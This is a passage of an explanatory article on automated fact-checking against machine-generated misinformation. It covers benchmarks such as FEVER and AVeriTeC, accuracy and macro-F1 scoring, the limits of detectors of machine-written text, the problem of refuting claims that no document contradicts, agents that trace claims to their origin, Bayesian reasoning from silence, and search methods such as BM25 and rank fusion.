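# Automated fact-checking against machine-generated misinformation, and what it cannot verify

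## What an automated fact-checker does

Automated fact-checking uses software to assess whether claims are true. A typical system takes a claim, searches a collection of documents or the web for relevant passages, and returns a verdict with an explanation. Journalists do the same work by hand, either inside a newspaper before publication or at outside organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) notes that a professional may need several hours or days to check one claim, and false claims appear much faster than that. The newest automated checkers use language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. Language models can also write false text in almost any quantity.

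The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* distinguishes misinformation, which is false information that people share without meaning harm, from disinformation, which is false information that people knowingly share to cause harm. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) defines misinformation more broadly, as false or misleading information that passes for legitimate news, whatever the intent. The broader definition suits automated checking better because comparing a claim with documents does not reveal anyone's motives.

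A machine-written falsehood is false or misleading text that a language model produced, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023) and *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs* (2023) both distinguish deliberate generation, where a user prompts a model for falsehoods, from hallucination, where a model produces untrue text that nobody asked for. The distinction hardly matters for fact-checking, because the claim to check is the same whether a student pasted a chatbot's invented statistic into an essay or a propagandist asked for that statistic.

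### One claim from start to finish

The claim "Telemundo is an English-language television network" comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers, that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues published in *FEVER* (2018). The people who prepared and labelled the items extracted facts from Wikipedia and altered them, for instance by negating a statement or swapping one thing for another of the same kind. The Telemundo claim looks like a swap, since the network broadcasts in Spanish.

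A system first has to choose which claims to check. Guo and colleagues describe two ways to choose, by whether the public would want to know if a claim is true or by whether readily available evidence could settle it. The first is subjective and changes with the news. "I woke up at 7 am today" fails the second test because nobody can collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful" fails it because it is an opinion. The Telemundo claim is easy to settle, but a newsroom would be unlikely to spend time on it. FEVER skips this stage by supplying the claims.

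The fact-checker then retrieves evidence. The original FEVER system compared the words in the claim with those in Wikipedia pages, giving rare words more weight. It kept the five closest pages, then the five sentences in them that most resembled the claim. Claims with an unusual name, such as Telemundo, are easy to match. "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" is harder, because the sentence that refutes it is about Hawaii and may not mention Fiji. The method found all the necessary pages for 55% of the claims that Wikipedia could settle. The system in *TwoWingOS* (2018) also matched names in the claim against page titles, which raised the figure to 90%. Newer systems have a language model write the search queries and search again if the results are inadequate.

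The system must then work out whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim. For Telemundo, the relevant evidence is the opening sentence of its Wikipedia article, which contains the words "American Spanish-language". *TwoWingOS* gives this claim as an example of an error, in which its system retrieved the right sentence but still returned "supported". This was probably because the system's vocabulary lacked both "Spanish-language" and "English-language", so it initially represented each term with random numbers that carried no meaning. The same system also failed on the claim that the film *Home for the Holidays* stars a famous American actor. Its search returned unhelpful pages, such as "Home", "American" and one for a song with the film's title, so it had no evidence and returned "not enough information". That verdict was reasonable without evidence, but the benchmark counted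 it as wrong. A better search could have fixed the film error but not the Telemundo error, because the system had already found the right sentence for Telemundo.

The last step is to explain the verdict. The simplest explanation displays the retrieved sentence, which Guo and colleagues consider weak because it leaves out how the system got from the evidence to the verdict. A fuller explanation might read, "Telemundo is a Spanish-language network according to its Wikipedia article, so the claim is wrong." This explanation is grounded, meaning a reader can trace its statements to cited evidence that supports them. To also be faithful, it must state what actually determined the system's verdict.

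An explanation can be grounded without being faithful. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a system that uses a fairly small language model (nine billion parameters). The claim, also from FEVER, was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved a sentence saying that the holiday does honour them. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. Because the model had not marked any passage as supporting the claim, an automatic rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information". The reasoning was correct but did not explain why the final label was wrong.

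### The four verdicts

FEVER has three labels: supported, refuted, and not enough information. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a benchmark of real claims, adds a fourth for conflicting evidence.

A claim counts as supported when the evidence backs it and refuted when the evidence contradicts it. Support may require more than one document. To support the FEVER claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a system needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's population rank.

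The verdict that most later work calls "not enough evidence" means that the documents found do not settle the claim, not that the claim is false. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but this does not refute the claim, because people can hold two citizenships. They therefore advised their annotators to choose "not enough information" unless they found something more explicit, such as a statement that Canada had denied her citizenship. A similar, if pedantic, objection applies to the Telemundo example, since a network might broadcast in two languages. The refutation works only if "Spanish-language" is a full description. The line between "refuted" and "not enough evidence" depends partly on how much background knowledge the annotators use. A checker that withholds a true-or-false verdict abstains, and several of the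 studies examine whether systems abstain when they should.

Conflicting evidence covers both sources that disagree and cherry-picking, where a claim is technically true but misleads by leaving out context. *Fact Checking* (Vlachos and Riedel, 2014), an early paper on automating the task, gives an example. George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, claimed that "real household disposable income is rising". Journalists at Channel 4 found that income had risen in the most recent quarter, and in 2012 compared with 2011, but had fallen over the latest four quarters compared with the four before. They rated the claim half true.

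The labels deliberately avoid the words "true" and "false". Many systems never assess the evidence itself, so they can report at most that their sources support or contradict a claim. Thorne and colleagues chose their labels this way because Wikipedia was the only source in their test, and they did not think it was the only one worth consulting.

### How researchers score a checker

Automated fact-checkers are usually scored on accuracy, the share of claims that receive the right verdict. Accuracy can make a system look better than it is when one verdict is much more common than the others. The table below shows invented results for 100 claims and leaves out the conflicting-evidence verdict for simplicity.

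| Correct verdict | Checker returned "supported" | Checker returned "refuted" | Checker returned "not enough evidence" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (20 claims) | 14 | 5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Refuted (70 claims) | 4 | 65 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Not enough evidence (10 claims) | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The checker got 14 + 65 + 2 = 81 claims right, so its accuracy is 81%. Precision is how often a verdict is right when the checker gives it. This checker returned "not enough evidence" four times and was right twice, a precision of 0.50. Recall is the share of claims deserving a verdict that received it. Two of the ten claims that deserved "not enough evidence" received it, a recall of 0.20. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the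 F1 scores for each verdict, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. In the table it is 0.63. The accuracy figure does not show that the checker labeled six of the ten "not enough evidence" claims as refuted.

Real results show the same gap between accuracy and macro-F1. About 61% of the claims in AVeriTeC's development set are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would reach 61% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 19%. Chen, He and Li (2026), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, tested a system called SkillCheck on this set. With GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, it reached 74.8% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 50.2%. With the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy rose to 76.9% but macro-F1 fell to 47.7%. The margins of error overlap, so these differences between the models may be noise, but they are a reason to look at both measures.

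Some benchmarks also test whether a system finds the right evidence. Thorne and colleagues' first system gave the right label for 50.9% of FEVER's test claims, where random guessing would give about 33%. The score fell to 31.9% when a "supported" or "refuted" verdict counted only if the system also retrieved the sentences that annotators had marked as sufficient to settle the claim. Part of that drop occurred because the system sometimes found good evidence that the annotators had missed.

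### Who wrote a text, and whether it is true

A detector of machine-written text looks for statistical traces of style to estimate whether a person or a language model produced the text. It does not check whether the text is true, so it cannot do a fact-checker's job, though people sometimes expect it to.

A detector that correctly identifies machine-written text can still mislead anyone who uses it to judge whether the text is true. Suppose a news agency's software turns an official table of election results into a short, accurate report that the incumbent held a district by 312 votes. A good detector flags the report as machine-written. Now suppose a resident writes a post, without using software, claiming that the polling station on the high street closed at noon, when it stayed open all evening. The detector passes this false post as human-written.

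Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) made this point early and tested it in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. They took the detector that came with Grover, a language model trained on news, and trained it further on examples of two tasks, detecting machine-written text and detecting false statements. In the first task, it identified with 95% accuracy articles in which a machine had written a single sentence. For the second, they used Grover to answer questions about CNN articles, labelled the answers true or false by hand, and used the detector to tell them apart. Its accuracy was 71%, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. Part of that accuracy came from false answers in the dataset tending to be longer, and on short false answers it fell to 62%.

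The contrast between 95% and 71% somewhat overstates the gap because the texts differed. On the question-answering texts, the detector told machine from human writing with 83% accuracy. In a more telling test, Schuster and colleagues reversed the meaning of a couple of statements in human-written *New York Times* articles by removing one "not" or "no" and inserting another elsewhere. The detector told the altered articles from the originals with 53% accuracy, about as good as guessing.

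They also gave the question-answering task to two volunteers. One worked from the text alone and reached an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector. The other could look things up and reached 0.84. With one person in each condition and about 100 examples, the size of that difference is very uncertain, though its direction is unsurprising. The language models in these experiments are primitive by current standards, but the argument does not depend on them. Honest writers and liars can use the same model, and the more honest writers use it, the less readers can infer about a text's truth from a label saying a machine wrote it.

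### From 106 statements to search agents

The field has tried to automate looking things up since Vlachos and Riedel's 2014 proposal. They split the work into extracting statements, constructing questions about them, obtaining answers from relevant sources and reaching a verdict, and they had 106 statements to try it on. In 2018, FEVER supplied 185,445 claims, enough to train classifiers, but the claims were artificial and the evidence came from a single source. In 2023, AVeriTeC supplied 4,568 claims that fact-checking organisations had examined, for systems to check against the web. *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) traces a shift from classifiers, whose evidence often came with the dataset, to language models that work from retrieved documents, and more recently to agents, which are language models that operate search engines and other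 tools. One such agent, SkillCheck, plans a search, takes in the results and chooses its next step. It can also consult written procedures that Chen and colleagues derived from the fact-checking guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse.

All of this assumes that a suitable document is available. Vlachos and Riedel dropped statements whose verdicts had relied on material that was not online, such as personal communications. FEVER's annotators wrote their claims from Wikipedia, so Wikipedia usually contains the evidence needed to verify or refute them. Guo and colleagues observe that most approaches assume a trusted source and in effect define truth as agreement with it. Even a good source can contain contradictions. Thorne and colleagues found one Wikipedia page that ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another that ranked it 42nd.

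Glockner and colleagues compare the Telemundo claim with one that actually circulated, "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine". A page about Telemundo existed before anyone made the false claim about it, but nobody had written one stating that vaccine production would spare the sharks, because nobody had a reason to. Human fact-checkers still refuted the claim by finding out what it was based on. A language model can generate claims like this about any event that nobody has covered, and a checker that looks for a contradicting document won't find one. In other cases the document exists but is in private correspondence or behind a paywall, or the search returns a page that is itself false.

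## How human fact-checkers refute claims that no document contradicts

Professional fact-checkers often refute a false claim without finding any document that contradicts it. Glockner and colleagues read the fact-checking articles on 100 false claims, 50 from PolitiFact and 50 from Snopes, another American fact-checking site. They drew the claims at random, half from a dataset of claims made before 2019 and half from 2020 and 2021. They excluded 25 that could not be checked using text alone, for example because the fact-checker had to spot a manipulated photograph or a fake web page. For each of the other 75, they recorded the main strategy the fact-checkers used.

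### Four strategies

Fact-checkers can refute some claims with global counter-evidence, which contradicts a claim regardless of what the claim was based on. One claim was that nobody had ever asked Ron DeSantis, then governor of Florida, about the coronavirus. An interview transcript that includes such a question refutes it. Gathering such evidence can take a lot of work. Another claim was that illegal immigration was on nobody's mind until Donald Trump brought it up when announcing a run for president. To refute that, a fact-checker has to find the date of the announcement and then compare how often people mentioned illegal immigration before and after it.

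A fact-checker can use local counter-evidence only if they know what the claim was based on. For example, the false claim that the Biden administration would begin "spying" on bank and cash app accounts in 2022 was based on a piece of tax legislation. The legislation does not specifically rule out spying, so a fact-checker who came across it by chance would learn little. It refutes the claim only because the claimant relied on it and it does not support the claim.

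A fact-checker can also refute a claim by tracing it to a source that nobody should have believed. For example, the claim that a terrorist in Barcelona was a cousin of Barack Obama came from a satirical article. Finally, fact-checkers sometimes reject a claim because they looked for trustworthy support and found none.

| Main strategy | Requires knowing the claim's basis? | Claims from before 2019 | Claims from 2020–21 | All claims |
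|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local counter-evidence | Yes | 19 | 16 | 35 (47%) |
| Global counter-evidence | No | 10 | 10 | 20 (27%) |
| Non-credible source | Yes | 9 | 5 | 14 (19%) |
| No supporting evidence | No | 1 | 4 | 5 (7%) |
| Other (expert statements only) | No | 0 | 1 | 1 (1%) |
| Total | | 39 | 36 | 75 |

In 49 of the 75 cases, the refutation needed what Glockner and colleagues call the source guarantee, the assurance that a document is the source the claimant relied on, or refers to it. To get this assurance, a fact-checker usually needs the claim's original context, such as the post it appeared in, and may have to follow the claim across several platforms.

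These figures are rough. With 75 claims, the true share could be anywhere from about 54% to 75% from sampling error alone. Many articles also combine strategies, so the researchers had to judge which was the main one. In a pilot with ten claims, two of them agreed on nine.

### Half a million sharks

The claim that half a million sharks could die for COVID-19 vaccines began as a conditional estimate. Some vaccines contain squalene, an oil typically from shark livers, as part of an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. In *How Many Sharks are Vaccines Demanding?*, Joshua Soll estimated for the conservation group Shark Allies how many sharks the world would need if COVID-19 vaccines also contained squalene.

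The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. Smithsonian Magazine reported that one such adjuvant, MF59, contains about 9.75 milligrams of squalene per dose, so one dose for each of 7.8 billion people would take about 76 tonnes. At Soll's estimate of 3,000 sharks per ton, that is about 228,000 sharks for one dose each and 456,000 for two, close to Shark Allies' own figures of nearly 250,000 and nearly half a million. Soll added that the estimates would apply only if manufacturers produced an adjuvant from shark squalene. Southern Fried Science, a marine science blog, called the half-million figure a worst case because it assumed vaccinating everyone on Earth.

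In December 2021 a Facebook page called "Unknown Facts" posted the half-million figure without the condition. The post did not mention squalene, Shark Allies or any particular vaccine, so PolitiFact had to supply those details. It said only that the post appeared to refer to squalene and that the Shark Allies statement seemed to be its basis. This let PolitiFact point out that none of the nine COVID-19 vaccines then in use contained squalene. It also cited an analysis by *The New York Times*, which found that the figure depended on too many variables to verify.

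This is a somewhat worse example of a claim without counter-evidence than Glockner and colleagues suggest, because PolitiFact was not the first to look into it. Snopes had examined the Shark Allies estimate in October 2020, and the CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact-checks, lists its verdict as "uncertain". Later that month Shiffman (2020), in *Is the Manufacturing of a COVID-19 Vaccine a Threat to Shark Conservation?*, answered readers who had seen a petition with the same number, and explained that vaccine makers can get squalene without sharks. A checker working in December 2021 could have found both articles. They existed only because the claim was already going around, however, and whoever checked it first had nothing like them. (When such articles end up in a benchmark that is supposed to test new claims, researchers call them leaked evidence.)

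The ingredient lists are also close to global counter-evidence. If no vaccine in use contains squalene, then nobody is killing sharks to make one, wherever the claim came from. The word "could" is the only reason the lists don't refute the claim outright, since a later vaccine might use squalene. That was a real possibility in autumn 2020, when several vaccines in testing contained it. "Uncertain" was a reasonable verdict in October 2020, and "misleading", PolitiFact's word for the post, was reasonable fourteen months later.

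### The argument against checking by text alone

Glockner and colleagues conclude that automated fact-checking, as researchers had defined the task by 2022, could not refute most real misinformation.

1. False claims tend to spread where reliable information is scarce, so before anyone has checked them there is often no document that contradicts them.
2. A fact-checker can still refute such a claim by showing that its basis does not support it.
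3. Doing so requires the source guarantee.
4. An automated checker that sees only the claim's text has to pick documents by comparing their content with the claim. A claim that distorts a document differs from it in content, so the comparison cannot establish that the two belong together.
5. The checker could connect them if it already knew that the claim was a distortion. But then it would already know that the claim was false, which is what it was trying to find out.

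It follows that such a checker can refute only the claims for which global counter-evidence exists, 20 of the 75.

The circularity is easiest to see in another of their examples. People shared a claim that a protest in Holland was against COVID-19 measures, when it was against gas extraction. If a checker finds an accurate news report about the gas protest, the report refutes the claim only if both concern the same event. Otherwise, they can both be true, and the checker cannot tell from the wording which is the case. A checker who already knew the claim was false could guess that it misdescribed the gas protest, but the checker does not know that yet.

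The share of claims that no document contradicts depends on which claims are sampled. PolitiFact and Snopes choose claims that are prominent and potentially harmful, and the sample contains only those they rated false or mostly false, so it differs greatly from the mix of things that people doubt. Fewer than 10% of the claims that PolitiFact checked in 2021 were correct. By contrast, Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected public requests to Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, to say whether a post was true. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. That figure depends on Grok's accuracy, though a second AI system agreed with about four fifths of a sample of its verdicts. Many everyday doubts concern a date, a price or a quotation, and a contradicting document probably exists more often for those than for the rumours that reach PolitiFact.

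The count of 20 includes only claims that fact-checkers actually refuted with global counter-evidence. A journalist who discovers that a story came from a satirical site has no reason to look for a family tree as well. The number of claims that global counter-evidence could refute is therefore probably higher than 20, but these articles don't show how much higher.

Showing that a claim has a bad basis is a weaker result than showing that it is false. Fact-checkers examined the claim that 90% of rural women and 55% of all women in Morocco are illiterate. No comparable statistics existed, and they refuted the claim because it relied on a decade-old request report from USAID, the American aid agency, which leaves the real rates unknown. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, cites a relevant distinction between showing that a statement is false and showing that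 somebody's argument for it is faulty. Under the labels that automated checkers use, the Moroccan claim arguably deserves "not enough evidence". Part of the gap between professionals and machines may therefore come from different definitions of "refuted".

The weaker result is often enough, though. If the only reason to believe a claim turns out to be worthless, the claim is only as likely as it was before anyone made it. "This terrorist is Barack Obama's cousin" was extremely unlikely to begin with, while the likelihood of "more than half of the women in this country cannot read" depends on the country.

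Fact-checkers also need less than a "guarantee". PolitiFact accepted "seems to be the basis", and a machine could too, which weakens the circularity argument. A search for half a million sharks and a vaccine leads to Shark Allies because the number and the subject are such an odd combination, and a checker can notice the match without judging whether the claim is true. The Dutch protest claim has no such distinctive details, so the argument holds for claims like it. For those, the checker needs the post itself, its date, or the pictures that came with it.

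The argument is strongest against systems that are given only a sentence. Most benchmarks fit this description when Glockner and colleagues wrote, and some later researchers kept the restriction on purpose. *Face the Facts! Evaluating RAG-based Pipelines for Professional Fact-Checking* (2024) describes a test that used articles from Full Fact and the documents they linked to. The researchers removed the link to the claim's own source because they thought it might add nothing or mislead. This makes sense if the documents are supposed to be reliable statements of fact, but it also takes away the document that fact-checkers needed in about two thirds of Glockner and colleagues' cases.

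Earlier annotation work supports the point that a useful document often neither confirms nor contradicts the claim. Glockner and colleagues cite a dataset in which annotators compared claims with passages that Snopes had quoted in its articles. In 45.5% of cases, the annotators could not say that the passage supported or contradicted the claim. The journalists had quoted those passages because they knew how each one related to the claim's history.

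### Agents that trace a claim to its origin

Current agents can open the original post, run a reverse image search and follow links. Mike Caulfield, who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, gives the most optimistic account of their abilities. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (2026), he describes tuning an agent on a couple of hundred items, then leaving it to work overnight on 82 other photographs from X. By morning it had produced 82 written checks, which he called brilliant and beyond what even one person in a thousand could do.

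One photograph supposedly showed the actor John Cena wearing a red floral dress in public. The agent found the original, a press photograph from a Melbourne film set that an Australian newspaper had published in February 2023. In it, Cena wears a black T-shirt and a checked skirt. The agent matched the two pictures by the paper in Cena's hand, a truck's taillight and a white car in the background. This amounts to a source guarantee, and the agent obtained it without assuming that the picture was fake.

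Another image supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent found global counter-evidence. Gomez said in a 2011 interview that she had known Bieber for about two years. The shop display behind the children also included the game's Xbox edition, which did not go on sale in North America until June 2005.

These are impressive pieces of work, and the second would take a person a long time. But Caulfield's report is weak as a measurement, because he judged the output of his own tool, gave no error rate, and wrote that the checks still need human validation. Many of the checks reused older debunks, in some cases of the same photograph, which is useful to readers but is little evidence of how the tool handles new claims. Photographs are also largely the kind of material that Glockner and colleagues set aside. An altered picture usually keeps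 recognisable pieces of the original that software can search for, but a rumour retold in new words may not.

For text, the closest test is *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026), which uses sets of web pages written about invented places and things so that no model could already know the answer. In one set, every page gives 1204 as the founding date of a town called Veramoor, and every page ultimately relies on one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Across 100 such sets, GPT-4o-mini reported the claim as established 96% of the time and GPT-4o 72%. GPT-5.5, o3, and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku did so in 5% of sets or fewer. These five models accepted between 79% and 100% of matching claims backed by two or more independent primary records, so they were not simply refusing everything.

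Some of that success came from the way the weak source was written. When Jiao and colleagues gave every page the same neutral style, so that only the citations showed whether the pages shared an origin, Haiku and Sonnet accepted most of the claims that rested on a single origin. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus still distinguished sharply between shared and separate origins. A system can also identify a weak source correctly and then lose that information between steps. GPT-4o recognised the weak origin in 97 of 100 cases when asked about it directly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary cut that number to 3.

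The models in this test received all the relevant pages, including the one where the claim began. An agent on the open web has to find that page first, and its author may have deleted it or posted it in a private group. Chen and colleagues tested agents that search for themselves. They built SkillCheck by giving an existing agent, DEFAME, their written instructions, which include steps for judging whether sources are independent. SkillCheck's accuracy on AVeriTeC was 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points higher than DEFAME's, depending on the model. Most of the gain came from using the instructions while searching. The instructions cover many other things, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from tracing claims to their origins.

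Publishers can attach a signed record to a photograph or video showing where the file came from, which would provide part of the source guarantee without an investigation. The main standard is C2PA. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports a flaw in how programs handle the trusted timestamps in these records, which lets an attacker cast doubt on genuine ones. Even a perfect record would identify only the file and would not reveal what the writer of a false caption had been reading.

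The circularity argument seems right about systems given only a sentence, but too pessimistic about agents with access to the original post. We don't yet know how often agents can trace a text claim that has no distinctive number, name or picture.

### When silence counts against a claim

In five of the 75 cases, fact-checkers rejected a claim mainly because they found nothing to support it. Philosophers traditionally call this an argument from ignorance and class it as a fallacy. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue that many such arguments are legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak.

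How weak depends on how likely a report would be if the claim were true. Call that probability r, and count only reports that the checker's search would find. Suppose for now that a false claim never produces a supporting report. Then silence is certain if the claim is false and has probability 1 − r if the claim is true. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives

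odds that the claim is true after silence = odds before × (1 − r)

The probability that the claim is true falls from even odds to (1 − r) ÷ (2 − r). The values of r in the table below are only illustrative, but the two starting points are more realistic. Even odds are close to what Grok found for the posts that people asked it about. The other, 11%, is the share of PolitiFact's verdicts that were "true" or "mostly true", a figure Wack and Warren take from earlier research.

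| Claim | r | Chance it is true after silence, starting from 50% | Starting from 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earthquake destroyed part of a capital city last week | 0.95 | 5% | 0.6% |
| A fight broke out at a village fair last week | 0.2 | 44% | 9% |
| A minister insulted a colleague in a private conversation | 0 | 50% | 11% |

A lack of reports nearly settles whether the earthquake happened. It barely changes the probability of the village fight and doesn't change that of the private conversation. The last column also shows how a checker could look accurate for the wrong reason. If it treated a lack of reports as refutation and checked only claims that PolitiFact had selected, it would be right about the village fight 91% of the time, but 89 of those percentage points would come from PolitiFact's selection.

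Stephens uses the example of a cabin in the snow to explain when this kind of inference is valid. The absence of bear tracks outside is evidence that no bear has visited, as long as tracks are more likely after a visit than without one. The inference fails if nobody looked. It also fails if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, because the snow would then be smooth whether or not a bear came. Governments that censor the press and companies that delete posts can likewise remove evidence, and a checker that does not know about them will read too much into an empty search. Stephens also cautions that the argument establishes only the direction in which belief should move. The size of the change depends on r, which the checker has to estimate.

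Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, explains the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's conditions for knowing something on the basis that "if it were true, I would have heard about it by now". Someone must have the job of reporting that kind of thing, and must reliably find it out and publish it. Enough time must have passed for them to do so. No report must have appeared so far, and a report would have to reach the person making the inference.

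Each of these except the silence itself can lower r. If there is a 90% chance that somebody covers the subject, a 90% chance that they find out and publish, a 90% chance that they have done so by now and a 90% chance that the search finds the result, then r is only 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the claim was as likely to be true as false before the search, there is still a 26% chance that it is true after the search finds nothing.

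For a machine, the last of these conditions depends on search quality. Suppose that if a council vote had taken place, there is a 95% chance that a local newspaper would have printed exactly one article about it, and that the search would find that article 55% of the time, about as often as the original FEVER system found the pages it needed. Then r is about 0.52, and finding no article leaves a 32% chance that the vote took place, compared with 5% for a perfect search. Search quality matters less for a claim about an earthquake, because the search would have to miss thousands of articles.

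In Bayruns García's own example, Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s, hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. He dismisses the claim because he is sure the *Detroit Free Press would have reported it. The claim is true, but the newspapers have not covered it because of the same racial injustice it describes. Jim reasons in the same way as someone who sees no news of a war with Canada and concludes that there isn't one. He is wrong because he misjudges r, and he could not have learned this from his newspaper. An automated checker that relies on news archives has the same blind spots. Someone inventing a story can exploit them by setting it somewhere reporters rarely go, as happens with invented local news.

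Contrary to the earlier assumption, false claims sometimes produce supporting reports. If f is the probability that a false claim does so, silence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by (1 − r) ÷ (1 − f). Glockner and colleagues looked at search results for 100 false claims that had no obvious leaked evidence, and for 35 of them they found supporting pages that were themselves misinformation. If a checker counts every supporting page and f is 0.35, silence about the earthquake still leaves only a 7% chance that it happened. Silence about the village fight leaves a 55% chance, so it counts slightly in the claim's favour, because an invented fight would have been more likely to leave a trace online than a real one. That result is odd, and a value of f from widely shared rumours may not suit a village fair. But it shows that silence is informative only if the checker can tell trustworthy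 reports from the rest.

### Claims that no search can settle

"Not enough evidence" covers claims that are unsettled for different reasons, and the right next step depends on the reason.

Some claims cannot be checked yet. In early April 2018, a rumour spread that Khloé Kardashian had given birth over Easter. Fact-checkers rejected it on 5 April, and the birth on 12 April settled the matter. The claim about half a million sharks was also uncheckable in the autumn of 2020, when nobody knew which vaccines would succeed. The Moroccan literacy claim is still uncheckable, but a survey could settle it if somebody paid for one. A checker should abstain on such claims, record the date and look again later. An old verdict can become wrong without anyone having made a mistake. In five of the 100 cases above, the supporting evidence was genuine because a claim that was false when somebody made it had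 since come true.

Other claims can be checked only with private records that no web search will reach, such as a medical file, a company's internal emails or somebody's memory of a phone call. Human fact-checkers have an advantage here because they can telephone the people involved, and a press officer may answer a journalist from PolitiFact. Since r is close to zero for such claims, an empty search gives an automated checker no evidence, and it should leave the odds unchanged. The most useful thing it can do is name the record that would settle the question and who holds it.

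A third group of claims is uncheckable in principle because no possible record would settle them. Pure opinions are the easy cases, while harder ones mix a factual core with a disputed word, as in the claim that a Democratic health care plan was "a government takeover of our health programs". A fact-checker can establish what the plan contains, but whether that amounts to a takeover depends on how one defines the word. Professional fact-checkers regularly take on such claims. Glockner and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Nieminen and Sankari judged that 11% of the claims PolitiFact had verified were uncheckable. Sometimes a fact-checker can make such a claim checkable by choosing a definition, as with counting mentions of illegal immigration before and after Trump's announcement. The verdict then holds for that definition, and a reader who uses another can reasonably reject it.

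## Benchmark tests of finding evidence and judging it

A checker can fail to find the documents that settle a claim, or find them and misread them. Benchmarks can separate these failures because annotators have already marked the passages that settle each claim, called the reference evidence. In tests from 2025 and 2026, finding the evidence was a serious problem in any collection of realistic size. Models also got many claims wrong when given all the reference evidence, and longer searches helped less than one might expect.

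### How a checker searches

Pavlíček and colleagues use an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France", to show why searching is hard. A checker needs three passages to support it: "Mira founded Acme", "Mira was born in Alder" and "Alder is a city in France".

The oldest kind of search matches words. The standard formula is BM25, in which each word of the claim adds to a document's score. With the constants that Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, use, the amount is

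w × 2.5f ÷ (f + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75L))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the document, L is the document's length divided by the average document length, and w is a weight that is larger for rarer words. Leaving w aside, a word that appears once in a document of average length adds 1.0 to the score. A word that appears twice adds 1.43, and one that appears ten times adds 2.17, so further repetitions soon add little. One appearance in a document of twice the average length adds only 0.69.

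Word matching misses synonyms. If a claim is about a drug that "inhibits" tumour growth and the relevant abstract uses "suppresses", BM25 doesn't match the two verbs. Embedding models are meant to solve this by turning each text into a long list of numbers (768 in Pavlíček and colleagues' study), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the claim's, but these can be on the right topic without bearing on the claim.

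Many systems run both searches and combine the results. Because the two searches score passages on different scales, a common method called reciprocal rank fusion uses only the ranks. It gives each passage 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) from each list and adds the two values. The ranks below are made up.

| Passage | Rank by words | Rank by embedding | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira founded Acme | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.03252 |
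| Mira was born in Alder | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.03227 |
| Alder is a city in France | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.03200 |

The number 60 keeps a first-place ranking from counting too much. A passage that both searches rank tenth scores 0.0286, compared with 0.0164 for a passage that one search ranks first and the other misses.

A reranker, a model that reads the claim and a passage together, can then improve the order of the best candidates. This is slower than comparing two lists of numbers, so systems use it only on a shortlist. Pavlíček and colleagues shortlisted up to 40 passages and gave at most eight to the model that decides the verdict.

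In a collection of millions of passages, a single search for the Acme claim would probably not find "Alder is a city in France", which shares only the word "France" with the claim. An agent can read that Mira was born in Alder and then search for Alder. In the simplest design that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, the model checks whether the results are sufficient and, if not, asks for the missing fact. In another, the model writes up to three questions before searching. In the design that gives the agent the most freedom, it chooses its own searches, opens passages to read and decides when to stop.

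### AVeriTeC and its stricter score

AVeriTeC is well suited to testing such systems because it contains 4,568 real claims. According to *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025), the claims come from 50 fact-checking organisations, and each has a verdict, a written justification and details such as the speaker and date. The benchmark also includes about 1,000 stored web pages per claim so that researchers can compare systems on the same material.

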